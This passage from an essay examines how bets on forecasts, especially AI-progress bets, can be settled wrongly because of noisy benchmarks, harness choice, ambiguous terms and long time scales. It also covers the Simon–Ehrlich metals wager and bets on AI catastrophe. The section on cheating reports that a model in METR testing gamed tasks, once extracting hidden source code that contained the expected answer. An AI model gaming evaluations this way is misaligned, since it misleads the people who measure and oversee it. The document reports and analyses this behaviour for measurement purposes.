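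More bets help only if the errors are independent. If the same benchmark settles five bets and a fault in it would make all five results wrong, the limit of (1 − e)/e applies to the five as a group.

Many errors are more likely in one direction than the other. Suppose a judge never misses a real success but wrongly declares success in 10% of the cases where the event didn't happen. If Anna gave the event a 90% chance and Ben gave it 10%, a "yes" from this judge favours Anna by only 4.8:1, while a "no" still favours Ben by 9:1.

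### Few test items and faulty ones

A test score depends partly on which items the organisers happened to choose. If a system has the same chance p of solving each of n independent items, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

A score of 50% has a standard error of about 20 percentage points on a test of 6 problems, 8 on a test of 43 and 5 on a test of 100. A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad usually requires solving five of the six problems. If all the problems were equally hard, a system that could solve 60% of them would get at least five right about 23% of the time, and one that could solve 80% would do so about 66% of the time. A gold would therefore be only 2.8 times as likely if the higher estimate of the system's ability were correct.

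Olympiad problems vary widely in difficulty, and in 2025 this made the result even less informative. Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the six problems 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. An AI system had solved a problem rated 30 in a US contest that spring, and Google's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. The systems that won gold in 2025 failed only the problem rated 50, which was harder than any problem an AI had solved. A system that could solve problems rated up to 30 would have scored five out of six, and so would one that could solve problems rated up to 45.

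Epoch AI concluded that the medals gave little evidence about new capabilities. They did show that the systems were reliable, since each had one submission and wrote five proofs without a logical gap. Chen's ratings measure difficulty for people, which may not match difficulty for machines. No publicly available model had solved the first problem, the easiest for humans, in an independent test. But Epoch's writer read the proofs and saw no new ability in any of the five. The systems had solved the first problem with long algebra instead of a short geometric argument.

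Before the contest, Epoch AI had called medals a "fickle metric" because the score needed for gold depends only on how the human contestants do. Four complete solutions had been enough in three of the previous ten years, and the other years required five. A bet on gold is therefore partly a bet on the problems and the human contestants. Christiano and Yudkowsky could have tested AI ability more directly by betting on whether an AI would solve any problem that Chen rated 35 or above, but in 2025 the only such problem was the one rated 50.

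Some benchmark items are also broken. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis screened a popular coding benchmark and flagged nearly half of its tasks. The article doesn't name the benchmark, and SemiAnalysis was launching a rival test, so the figure needs independent confirmation. If 15% of a benchmark's items reject correct answers, a perfect system scores 85%, and a bet that AI will reach 90% can't be won. Items that accept wrong answers raise scores, which can settle the bet early in favor of the wrong side.

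### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that connects it to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the model under two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

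| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A bet that Astra would reach 90% wins at every effort level under one harness and loses at every level under the other. If the parties had instead bet on 60% under the Standard harness, the result would still have depended on the effort setting. They also can't assume that more effort always helps, since the model scored higher under the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort.

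ARC Prize regards both results as valid answers to different questions. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Someone who claims that AI can learn unfamiliar games would probably accept the Provider Adapter result.

Parties who made a bet in August 2026 had reason to expect this problem, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had covered the same two features, retained reasoning and compression, in late July. Even so, after Astra's release, a misleading comparison spread between its 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness and that TNW's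 own launch coverage had repeated the comparison. Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness.

The harness, the software environment a model runs in, can also change which model ranks first. On ShellBench, a test of everyday office and household tasks, Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in one harness and lost to it in another, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. Model choice usually affected scores more than the harness did, but the harness mattered more for stronger models.

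If the bet's terms don't specify which of two harnesses to use, and the judge is equally likely to choose either, the chance of a wrong settlement is half the chance that the harnesses disagree. A 20% chance of disagreement gives a 10% error rate and a limit of 9:1.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Bets often use METR's time horizon because it is a single figure in hours, but that figure is estimated from a fitted curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for the task suite METR used until November 2026.

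1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. Reviewers look for cheating and rescore the runs affected.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

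If t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

With a horizon of 16 hours and β equal to 1, the agent should succeed on 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks.

Six attempts at the same task provide less information than single attempts at six different tasks. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, the correlation between two attempts at the same task was about 0.67. By the formula for effective sample size, six attempts at one task then count as 1.4 independent tasks.

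Errors in the human times matter too. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the human sample as very small and biased, and METR says its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too. That would distort the result of a bet on when AI reaches an eight-hour horizon, but not a bet on the growth rate.

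#### Intervals and the ceiling

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it fails. By January 2026, its suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete (METR, 2026). In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

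For Claude Mythos Preview, measured that spring, the interval was 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower, or 2.7 doublings, which is about 11 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

If measurement errors follow a bell curve on a scale of doublings, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 doublings. A model whose true horizon is one doubling above a bet's cutoff would measure below it about 7% of the time. A model half a doubling above would do so 23% of the time, which limits the likelihood ratio to 3.3:1.

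Measurement noise also weakens bets on the exact figure. In the earlier example, Anna expected a horizon of 16 hours and Ben expected 8. Adding the noise to both forecasts cuts the expected evidence per outcome from 0.72 bits to 0.49, so they would need about nine outcomes instead of six.

Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable. In January Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had given a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Her median was above the level that the suite could measure reliably, so a bet on it would have needed a different test. After Opus 4.6's result of 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative, though she did not take that figure literally.

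METR released a new task suite in November, with tasks that should take people far longer, as Newsroom America reports. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That would be roughly 40 hours, but the article gives no interval, and a figure from the new suite is not directly comparable with forecasts about the old one. Anyone who bet on "METR's time horizon" in January has to decide which suite the phrase referred to.

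#### Cheating by the model

How cheating is scored can matter even more than which tasks are chosen. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
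|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A bet on 24 hours loses under the first rule and wins under the other two. The first rule is METR's standard practice, so a judge could defend using it if the terms require only that METR's figure decide the bet. But METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, so a bettor who lost on the 11.3 figure could reasonably complain.

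### Alexander's bet on image generation

A bet can also go wrong when everyone can see the outcome. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI would learn to combine the parts of a picture correctly within three years. Image generators at the time often drew the right objects but mixed up how they were related. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* gives the five test pictures:

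- a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, in stained glass
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art.

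A model would get ten attempts at each of the five prompts, and Alexander would win if it got every detail right at least once for three of them. The test date was 1 June 2025. If the two men disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had already won his bet. He thought Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he made allowances for a robot that did not look much like a farmer. Commenters objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters to check the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture, five thought an object near the llama was a bell on its tail, and none thought any robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

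The company checked again in January 2024, using OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and its head, Edwin Chen, ruled that the model had succeeded on two prompts. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether Chen would be satisfied by the end of 2023. The community forecast was 90% yes when the question resolved to no. Forecasters had to predict how strictly Chen would judge as well as how much the technology would improve, so their error is weak evidence that they misjudged AI progress.

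The final settlement was easier. On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT 4o produced all five scenes, each at the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*). Gwern still had to rule that a ball in a yellowish picture counted as red, but Alexander needed only three scenes, so the ruling could not change the result. In 2022 Alexander had either one success or three, depending on how two doubtful pictures were judged.

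Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won under the bet's terms but rejected his larger claim. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he noted that the prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the models' training data, or developers could have added similar examples. He quickly found new prompts of the same kind that 4o failed, including a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. Alexander had also reported a failure on a more complicated prompt.

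There is no direct evidence that anyone trained 4o on the five scenes, but the possibility adds to the chance of a false "yes" about general ability. If a model without that ability had a 20% chance of passing because the prompts were public, a pass could favour the hypothesis that the model has the ability by at most 5:1.

### Caplan's bet on deaths in France

Bryan Caplan's bet with the economist Raphael Franck set a clear threshold but no agreed way to count the deaths. Caplan would win $50 if riots and terrorism killed fewer than 500 people in France between 28 May 2008 and 28 May 2018, and Franck would win $50 otherwise. After the ten years, Caplan counted 265 deaths from terrorism, using figures that Wikipedia had taken from the Global Terrorism Database. He found no official count of deaths in riots but thought the best-known riots had killed nobody.

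Franck rejected this count. Caplan explained on Econlib that Franck counted the 2015 crash of Germanwings Flight 9525 as terrorism and nearly everyone killed by French police as a rioter. The co-pilot crashed that plane deliberately, and 150 people died. One reader worked out that including those deaths raises the total only to 415. Franck therefore needed at least 85 more deaths from police killings, and most people would not call everyone shot by the police a rioter.

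Caplan's claim to have won looks strong, but someone who has read only his account can't rule out that he misread the evidence. Caplan regretted that he and Franck had not named a data source and an arbiter, and said he would take the bet again only if both were named.

### Better terms and what they cost

The first remedy is to specify the measurement in advance. The parties should name the version of the test, the harness, the model settings, how they will treat cheating, and the page the figure will come from. They should also say when someone will read that page and whether later corrections count. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected an error in its method, which changed figures it had already published. For ARC-AGI-3, a sufficient clause would be "the highest score on the Semi-Private set under the Standard harness, at any reasoning effort, on ARC Prize's leaderboard on 31 December."

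This takes almost no effort at the start, but the chosen test may stop measuring what the parties care about. Under the ARC-AGI-3 clause, a bet that Astra would reach 90% would have lost, even though the model could solve nearly every game with its developer's memory features. Parties who write their own prompts can also give them to the judge in a sealed file so no developer can train on them, but they then have to trust the judge to keep the file private for years.

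The parties should also name a fallback in case the main source disappears, changes or never covers the relevant model. METR warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the strongest models, and months after the release of Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, the page had no figures for them. The fallback could be the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points on that index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, but the conversion adds error and gives the parties more to negotiate. They should also name a second judge in case the first is unavailable. Alexander could not reach Chen for another ruling in late 2024.

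Using several measures reduces the error further. If three tests each give the wrong verdict 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the limit rises from 9:1 to 35:1. Using several judges also reduces the error. SemiAnalysis notes that human experts agreed only 71% of the time on a sample from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. If two judges of a yes/no bet agreed that often and erred independently, each would be wrong about 18% of the time.

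| Number of judges | Chance that the majority is wrong | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4.7 |
| 3 | 8% | 11 |
| 5 | 4% | 23 |

The parties have to find and perhaps pay the extra judges, who don't help if they all misread the same ambiguous sentence. Combining measures is also a mistake when they measure different things. Naam puts the 80% time horizon on real work at about nine minutes inside Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes inside OpenAI, while estimates based on benchmarks are in hours. A majority vote among such measures would hide the gap that a sceptic and an optimist most want to test, so they would learn more from a separate bet on each measure.

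The last remedy is to void the bet if the result falls close to the cutoff, so that both sides keep their money. Anna and Ben, who expect time horizons of 16 and 8 hours, could set the cutoff at 11.3 hours. With measurement noise like that for Claude Mythos Preview, about 17% of such bets would go to the wrong side. If they void every result between 8 and 16 hours, about 9% of the bets they settle would go to the wrong side. The expected evidence would also rise slightly, from 0.31 to 0.38 bits, because a narrow result would no longer count as a full win.

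In return, about 30% of their bets would end without a winner. Anna could also win only if the measurement were above 16 hours. METR considers measurements in that range unreliable on its old task suite, so she should insist on the new one.

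## How long a bet has to run

A bet can end too soon to show who was right, even if the measure is sound and the judge is fair. The best-known example is a bet about metals that the economist Julian Simon proposed to the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1980. Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, expected a growing population to make natural resources scarce and expensive. Simon expected people to find new supplies and substitutes, which would make resources cheaper.

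### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put $200 on each. Simon would pay him any rise in the basket's inflation-adjusted price over ten years, and Ehrlich would pay Simon any fall. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), all five metals became cheaper and the $1,000 basket lost $576, which Ehrlich paid.

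In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) asked who would have won if Simon and Ehrlich had started their bet in a different year. Using prices from 1900 to 2007, they found that Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of 98 ten-year periods and 59.0% of 83 twenty-five-year periods. In the version that Kiel and colleagues published in 2010, which included one more year of data, the figures were 61.6% and 59.5%. They concluded that Simon had been lucky, because the 1980s were among the 15 worst ten-year periods for the basket.

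The evidence that Ehrlich had the better side is weak too. The 98 ten-year periods overlap heavily (1980 to 1990 shares nine of its ten years with 1981 to 1991), so they contain only about ten separate decades. If each man had an even chance in every decade, Ehrlich would still win at least six out of ten 38% of the time. Overlapping periods add a little information, but even if they count as 13 independent decades, the standard error of Ehrlich's 61% win rate is about 14 percentage points. Distinguishing 61% from 50% with 80% power would take about 156 decades. The 25-year periods are even less informative, since the data contain only four that don't overlap.

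The choice of price index can also reverse the result. HumanProgress' *Luck or insight* divides the metal prices by the hourly pay of blue-collar workers instead of by consumer prices. Simon then wins 54.2% of the ten-year periods between 1900 and 2019. The original contract was void if the United States was at war on the settlement date. When the paper leaves out the war years, Simon wins 69.9% of the remaining 73 periods. But these periods overlap and amount to about seven separate decades, so his share is only about one standard error above 50%.

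HumanProgress also estimates that the working time needed to buy the basket fell by 87% between 1900 and 2019. Simon would still have won barely more than half of the ten-year bets, because the average fall was less than 2% a year and random price movements were much larger.

### When shocks accumulate

A metal's price starts each year where the previous year left it. For example, *Real metal prices* notes that tin's price fell more steeply after the International Tin Agreement, an attempt to control it, collapsed in 1985. The collapse came in the middle of the bet, and later events would not necessarily reverse its effect on the price.

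If shocks accumulate in this way, luck typically moves a price by σ√T over T years, where σ is the volatility, or the standard deviation of the yearly change. If the two forecast growth rates differ by Δ a year, the gap between the forecasts grows to ΔT. The wrong side wins if luck moves the price by more than half that gap in the wrong direction. The time needed to keep the chance of this down to a chosen level is

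T = (2zσ / Δ)²,

where z is 1.645 for a 5% chance.

Suppose Ehrlich had expected the price of the basket to rise by 1% a year and Simon had expected it to fall by 1%, with a yearly volatility of 15%. For the right side to have a 95% chance of winning, the bet would have had to run for (2 × 1.645 × 15 / 2)², or about 600 years. Over ten years, the right side would win 58% of the time.

The real volatility was probably at least that high. Open Access Government's *Metal price cycles, including copper, aluminum, and cobalt* (2025) puts yearly volatility since 1961 at 19% for copper and 15% for aluminium, with a correlation of 0.55 between their yearly movements. Aluminium was not in the bet, but Rossen's *What are metal prices like?* (2014) covers all five metals that were. Its figures for the spread and persistence of monthly prices imply yearly volatilities of about 19% for chromium, 20% for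 nickel, 21% for tin, 24% for copper and 26% for tungsten.

The metals' volatilities average 22%. If every pair of metals had a correlation of 0.55, the basket's volatility would be about 18%, because some of the movements would cancel out. Rossen finds that metals from different groups move together less reliably than those in the same group, and a correlation of 0.3 would lower the basket's volatility to 15%. At 18% volatility, the required times are as follows.

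| Gap between the forecast growth rates | Years needed for 5% error | Chance that a ten-year bet picks the right side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 880 | 57% |
| 5 points | 140 | 67% |
| 10 points | 35 | 81% |
| 20 points | 9 | 96% |

Doubling the gap cuts the required time to a quarter. Checking the price more often doesn't help, because the average growth rate depends only on the first and last prices.

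The strength of the evidence from the 1980 bet therefore depends on how far apart the two forecasts were, but neither man had to state a growth rate. The payment did record the size of the fall, 58%. If Ehrlich expected growth of 5% a year and Simon expected a fall of 5%, that result favours Simon's forecast by about 14:1, assuming that yearly changes in the logarithm of the price follow a bell curve. If they expected 1% in each direction, the ratio is only 1.7:1. HumanProgress puts the real fall at 36%, which would reduce the 14:1 to about 4:1. The bet was fairly good evidence against a forecast of steep price rises, but very weak evidence against a forecast of slow ones.

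#### Simulations, larger baskets and longer periods

Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good* (2022), treat the Simon-Ehrlich bet as a financial contract in which Simon sold Ehrlich's metals short. They simulated the bet many times, and Simon won 37% of the runs and Ehrlich 63%, according to *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022).

Any such simulation depends on a long-run price trend, which can only be estimated roughly from historical prices. With a volatility of 18%, a 63% chance of a rise over ten years implies real growth of about 1.9% a year. But even with more than a century of prices this volatile, the estimate of that growth rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Ehrlich's true chance of winning could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 82%, so the simulation doesn't show that he had the better side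 of the bet.

Emmett and Grabowski also thought that Simon should have bet on as many resources as possible, to make an unlucky result less likely. Adding resources helps only to the extent that their prices move separately. If every pair had a correlation of 0.55, even a bet on an unlimited number of resources would have a volatility of about 16%. With a gap of 2 points, that bet would have to run for about 720 years, down from about 880.

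A longer bet doesn't guarantee a stable answer either. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner (2025) imagines that Simon and Ehrlich made their bet in 1900. Simon would clearly have been ahead for the first 99 years, but by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than in 1900. Kirchner attributes this reversal largely to China's growth in the 2000s and the war in Ukraine.

### The rematch that never took place

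In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon fifteen new bets about trends over the ten years to 2004, including AIDS deaths, ocean fisheries and the gap between rich and poor. Simon refused. In *Care to Wager Again?*, Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) worked out who would have won. *Truth Serum* quotes their count of eleven wins for Ehrlich and Schneider, one for Simon and three bets too uncertain to call.

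In the second part of their study, Desrochers and colleagues extended the fifteen trends to the latest available data. Ehrlich and Schneider remained ahead, but their wins fell to nine and Simon's rose to three, with three still uncertain. AIDS deaths, for example, rose as Ehrlich and Schneider had predicted and then fell sharply.

Simon said he would rather bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy and food supply, than on conditions that might affect welfare. Desrochers and colleagues found that nearly all of his preferred measures improved, and concluded that his optimism was largely right. That conclusion relies on measures that Simon chose and Ehrlich never accepted. Each side had proposed questions it could expect to win, so a longer bet on either list would still not have been a fair test.

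Some of Simon's measures would have given quick answers. In the figures that *Truth Serum* quotes, global life expectancy was 66.1 years in 1994. It was 2.6 years above its 1994 level by 2004 and 6.5 years above it by 2018, an average gain of 0.26 years per year in the first decade and 0.28 afterwards. Because the trend was so steady, a bet on life expectancy could have settled a disagreement much sooner than a bet on metal prices.

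### When only the measurement is noisy

Benchmark results can jump around even if the ability they measure grows steadily. In that case the error in each measurement stays about the same size while the gap between two forecasts keeps growing. If each measurement has an error of s, the difference between a first and a last measurement has an error of s√2, and the required time is

T = 2√2 × z × s / Δ.

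Halving the gap now doubles the required time instead of quadrupling it. The formula also works roughly for prices that return to a normal level after each shock. Rossen's tests suggest that nickel prices behave this way, with a spread of about 34% around their average. For a 2-point gap in growth rates, a bet on nickel would then have to run for about 80 years, compared with 1,100 if shocks to its price accumulated forever.

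#### Doubling every four or every seven months

Suppose Anna expects METR's time horizon to double every four months and Ben expects it to double every seven. Anna forecasts 3 doublings a year and Ben 1.71, so the gap between their forecasts grows by 1.29 doublings a year. Each METR estimate has an error of about 0.7 doublings, based on METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference between two estimates then has an error of 0.7 × √2, or about 0.99 doublings.

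If Anna and Ben compare one estimate from the start of the bet with another from a year later, the wrong side wins about 26% of the time. To reduce this to 5%, the bet has to run for about 2.5 years (2 × 1.645 × 0.99 / 1.29).

By then, both forecasts would be far beyond what current tests can measure. If the starting horizon is 40 hours, roughly the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, Ben's forecast after two and a half years is about 780 hours, or 20 working weeks. Anna's is about 7,200 hours, or three and a half working years. Nobody could time a person on a task that long before the bet ended, so METR would have to rely on estimates of how long people would take, which would add to the measurement error and might lengthen the bet further.

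The bet would not have to run as long if Anna and Ben measured more models and fitted a line through all the estimates instead of using only the first and the last.

| Measurements | Error after one year | Years needed for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| First and last only | 26% | 2.5 |
| One every three months | 23% | 1.9 |
| One every month | 15% | 1.4 |

Taking twelve measurements a year instead of four shortens the bet by only about six months. Most of the information about the slope of the line comes from readings near the start and end of the period, so extra readings in the middle add little.

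#### What the calculation assumes

These figures are for independent errors. If the first and last estimates share some of their error, for example because METR overestimated how long people need for the same tasks, the shared part cancels. A correlation of 0.5 between the two errors would cut the required time from 2.5 years to 1.8. Changing the task suite would lengthen it. If the new suite gave horizons one doubling higher than the old one for the same model, the shift would be as large as the gap between Anna's and Ben's forecasts after nine months.

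The calculation also assumes that ability grows at a constant rate. If growth varies from year to year by half a doubling, the variations accumulate like shocks to a price. Anna and Ben's bet would then have to run for about three and a half years.

METR's estimates of doubling time depend heavily on the period measured. In March 2025, it reported a doubling about every seven months (about 213 days) since 2019. In January 2026, it reported 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimate since 2019 had changed little, but the 2026 estimate fell by more than half when the starting year moved from 2019 to 2024. That is the difference between 1.9 and 4.1 doublings per year, which is larger than the difference between Anna's and Ben's forecasts.

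Growth may really have sped up, or the later models may have scored well partly by luck. Either way, Anna and Ben should say whether they are forecasting the average growth rate over the whole bet or the rate at the end. A forecaster who expects growth to accelerate should write down a horizon for each date, because a single doubling time implies a constant growth rate.

### Investment returns as evidence

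An investor may point to profits from AI shares as proof that he understood where AI was heading. Share prices accumulate shocks as metal prices do, so this evidence also builds up slowly. The important quantity is

ratio = average yearly lead over the market / yearly volatility of that lead.

After T years, the expected lead, measured in standard errors, is the ratio multiplied by √T. A fund that beats the market by an average of 10 points a year, with a volatility of 20 points, has a ratio of 0.5. Its expected lead takes (2 / 0.5)², or 16 years, to reach two standard errors.

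Even then, bad luck would leave about half of such funds below the threshold. The formula for metal prices, with a gap of 10 points and a volatility of 20, gives the time needed to tell this fund from one with no advantage, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other.

| Ratio | Years until the expected lead is two standard errors | Years needed for 5% error either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 173 |
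| 0.5 | 16 | 43 |
| 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the fund has led the market by 10 points a year for two years. About 24% of funds with no advantage would do at least as well by luck. Reporting the result as 24 monthly returns doesn't strengthen the evidence, since the average still depends on the fund's total gain. Borrowing to double the investment doesn't help either, because it doubles both the lead and its volatility.

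Selection makes impressive records common. If 20 investors with no advantage each run an independent fund of this kind, the best fund will typically beat the market by about 26 points a year over the first two years. People are also most likely to hear about that fund.

A fund can raise its ratio by making many unrelated investments, but a portfolio of chip makers, data-centre owners and power companies may depend largely on the same belief about AI spending, and so count as only a few independent bets. The investor must also have disagreed with the market, because a correct forecast of rapid AI progress earns nothing extra if share prices already reflect it. A fund's profits therefore provide the best evidence about an AI forecast if the manager wrote down beforehand what he expected to happen, when, and how this differed from what prices implied.

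### Choosing the dates

#### The starting date

Simon could easily have lost his ten-year bet with Ehrlich on metal prices if it had begun in another decade. Paul Kedrosky counted the winners by starting year, and *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* reproduces his figures. Simon would have won eight of the ten bets that began in the 1980s but only four of the ten that began in the 1990s. The post argues, however, that prices later rose because China and India were getting richer, which was nearly the opposite of what Ehrlich had predicted. If so, Ehrlich could have won a later bet without the result supporting his view of the world.

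Metal prices may also follow long waves. Rossen finds four in about a century, with booms and slumps averaging around 15 years each, so a ten-year bet can fit entirely inside a slump. But the bettors can't rely on these waves to choose a fair starting date, because the evidence for regular waves disappears when researchers include earlier data, according to Open Access Government.

When measurements are noisy, one lucky result at the start can have a lasting effect on a bet. People often make a bet just after a new model has set a record, and record scores are more likely than others to be too high. If the starting estimate of a time horizon is 0.7 doublings too high, the error sets Anna back by the amount her forecast gains on Ben's in six and a half months. She and Ben can reduce this risk by averaging the results of several models measured around the starting date.

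Using an average price at the end of a bet also helps, because the result can depend on the end date. Our World in Data points out that nickel and chromium cost more in 1989 than in 1980, so both would have shown a price increase if the Simon–Ehrlich bet had ended in 1989 instead of 1990. *Keeping Tabs on Economic Bets* describes a five-year bet between John Tierney and Matthew Simmons on whether oil would average $200 in 2010. Using the whole year's average protected them from a brief spike on the final day, though not from a shock that lasted several years.

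#### Conceding early

Someone far behind in a bet may want to pay before the deadline, as Barnett did in his bet on AI milestones. This is reasonable if the result is almost certain, but an early lead can be misleading when shocks accumulate. If a price has no trend, whoever is ahead halfway through a bet on its direction loses one time in four. Even with a tenth of the time left, the leader loses about one time in ten.

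Concessions also distort a record if only one side makes them. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally good forecasters who make many ten-year bets on prices, and Ben concedes whenever he is behind after five years. He concedes half the bets and loses a quarter of the others, so he loses 62.5% overall instead of 50%. To prevent this, they can let whoever concedes pay early, but still record the outcome on the original date and judge the forecasts by it.

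#### Several short contracts

Anna and Ben may prefer yearly contracts to one long bet, because they get some results sooner and can stop if the measure breaks down. When shocks accumulate, they lose no evidence by doing this. For the metals basket, with a volatility of 18% and forecasts that differ by 10 points a year, a single ten-year bet on which forecast will be closer to the result is expected to provide 1.3 bits of evidence. Ten one-year bets are expected to provide 1.4 bits in total.

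Splitting a long bet into shorter ones can waste much of the evidence when measurements are noisy. Suppose Anna and Ben bet on the growth of time horizons in three separate one-year contracts, each with fresh estimates at its start and end. If each contract has a 26% chance of going to the wrong side, the wrong side will win at least two of the three about 17% of the time. A single three-year bet would go to the wrong side less than 3% of the time, because the gap between the forecasts would be three times as wide and the measurement error no larger.

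The bettors can keep the yearly payments without losing this advantage if they draw both forecasts once, from the same starting estimate, and never reset them. Each year they compare the latest estimate with the midpoint between the two forecasts for that year. The chance of a wrong result is 26% after the first year, 10% after the second and 3% after the third, so they should put most of the money on the last payment.

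## Bets on catastrophe and other rare events

A bet on whether AI will wipe out humanity can run for decades without giving strong evidence, because survival is the only result that anyone can observe. Suppose Anna gives a 50% chance that AI will do this by the end of 2035, and Ben gives it 1%. If people are still alive at the end of 2035, then

likelihood ratio = 0.99 / 0.50 = 1.98 in Ben's favour,

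which is almost exactly one bit. A bystander who trusted them equally at the start would now be 66% confident in Ben. If humanity dies out instead, the ratio is 50:1 in Anna's favour, or 5.6 bits, but nobody is left to change their mind. Anna can lose credit but never gain it.

The usual calculation of expected evidence does not account for this problem. It gives 0.92 bits if Ben is right and 2.33 bits if Anna is. Her figure overstates how well the bet tests her forecast, because it averages a small observable loss with a large gain that nobody could observe.

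A single yes/no outcome can meet the 20:1 standard only if one of the forecasters gave it a probability of 5% or less, so survival could meet it only if Anna were at least 95% sure of catastrophe.

Anna and Ben disagreed about how likely it was that anyone would survive, and Ben's probability was almost twice Anna's. By the ordinary rules of evidence, survival therefore counts slightly in Ben's favor, even though survivors could not have observed anything else.

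### Yearly hazard rates

Forecasters can also state a hazard rate, which is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose Anna's hazard rate for an AI catastrophe is 5% and Ben's is 0.1%. Each quiet year multiplies the ratio in Ben's favour by 0.999 / 0.95, or about 1.05. The time he needs to reach 20:1 is

log 20 / log(0.999 / 0.95) = about 60 years.

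| Anna's yearly hazard rate (Ben's is 0.1%) | Ratio for Ben after ten quiet years | Quiet years needed for 20:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 331 |
| 2% | 1.2 | 156 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 60 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 29 |
| 20% | 9.2 | 14 |

In each row, Ben reaches 20:1 when Anna's yearly risks add up to about three. If she puts the risk at 5% a year, she gives humanity a 4.6% chance of lasting that long.

The table is based on a constant hazard rate, but someone who worries about AI may think the danger hasn't started yet. If Anna expects almost no risk until AI systems can outwit governments, and 5% a year after that, Ben can learn nothing about her forecast from the quiet years before that point. He could fairly complain, though, if she postponed the start of the dangerous period after each quiet year. To prevent this, she can write down a hazard rate for each year in advance, or name an observable event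 that will mark the start of the period.

### Paying the pessimist first

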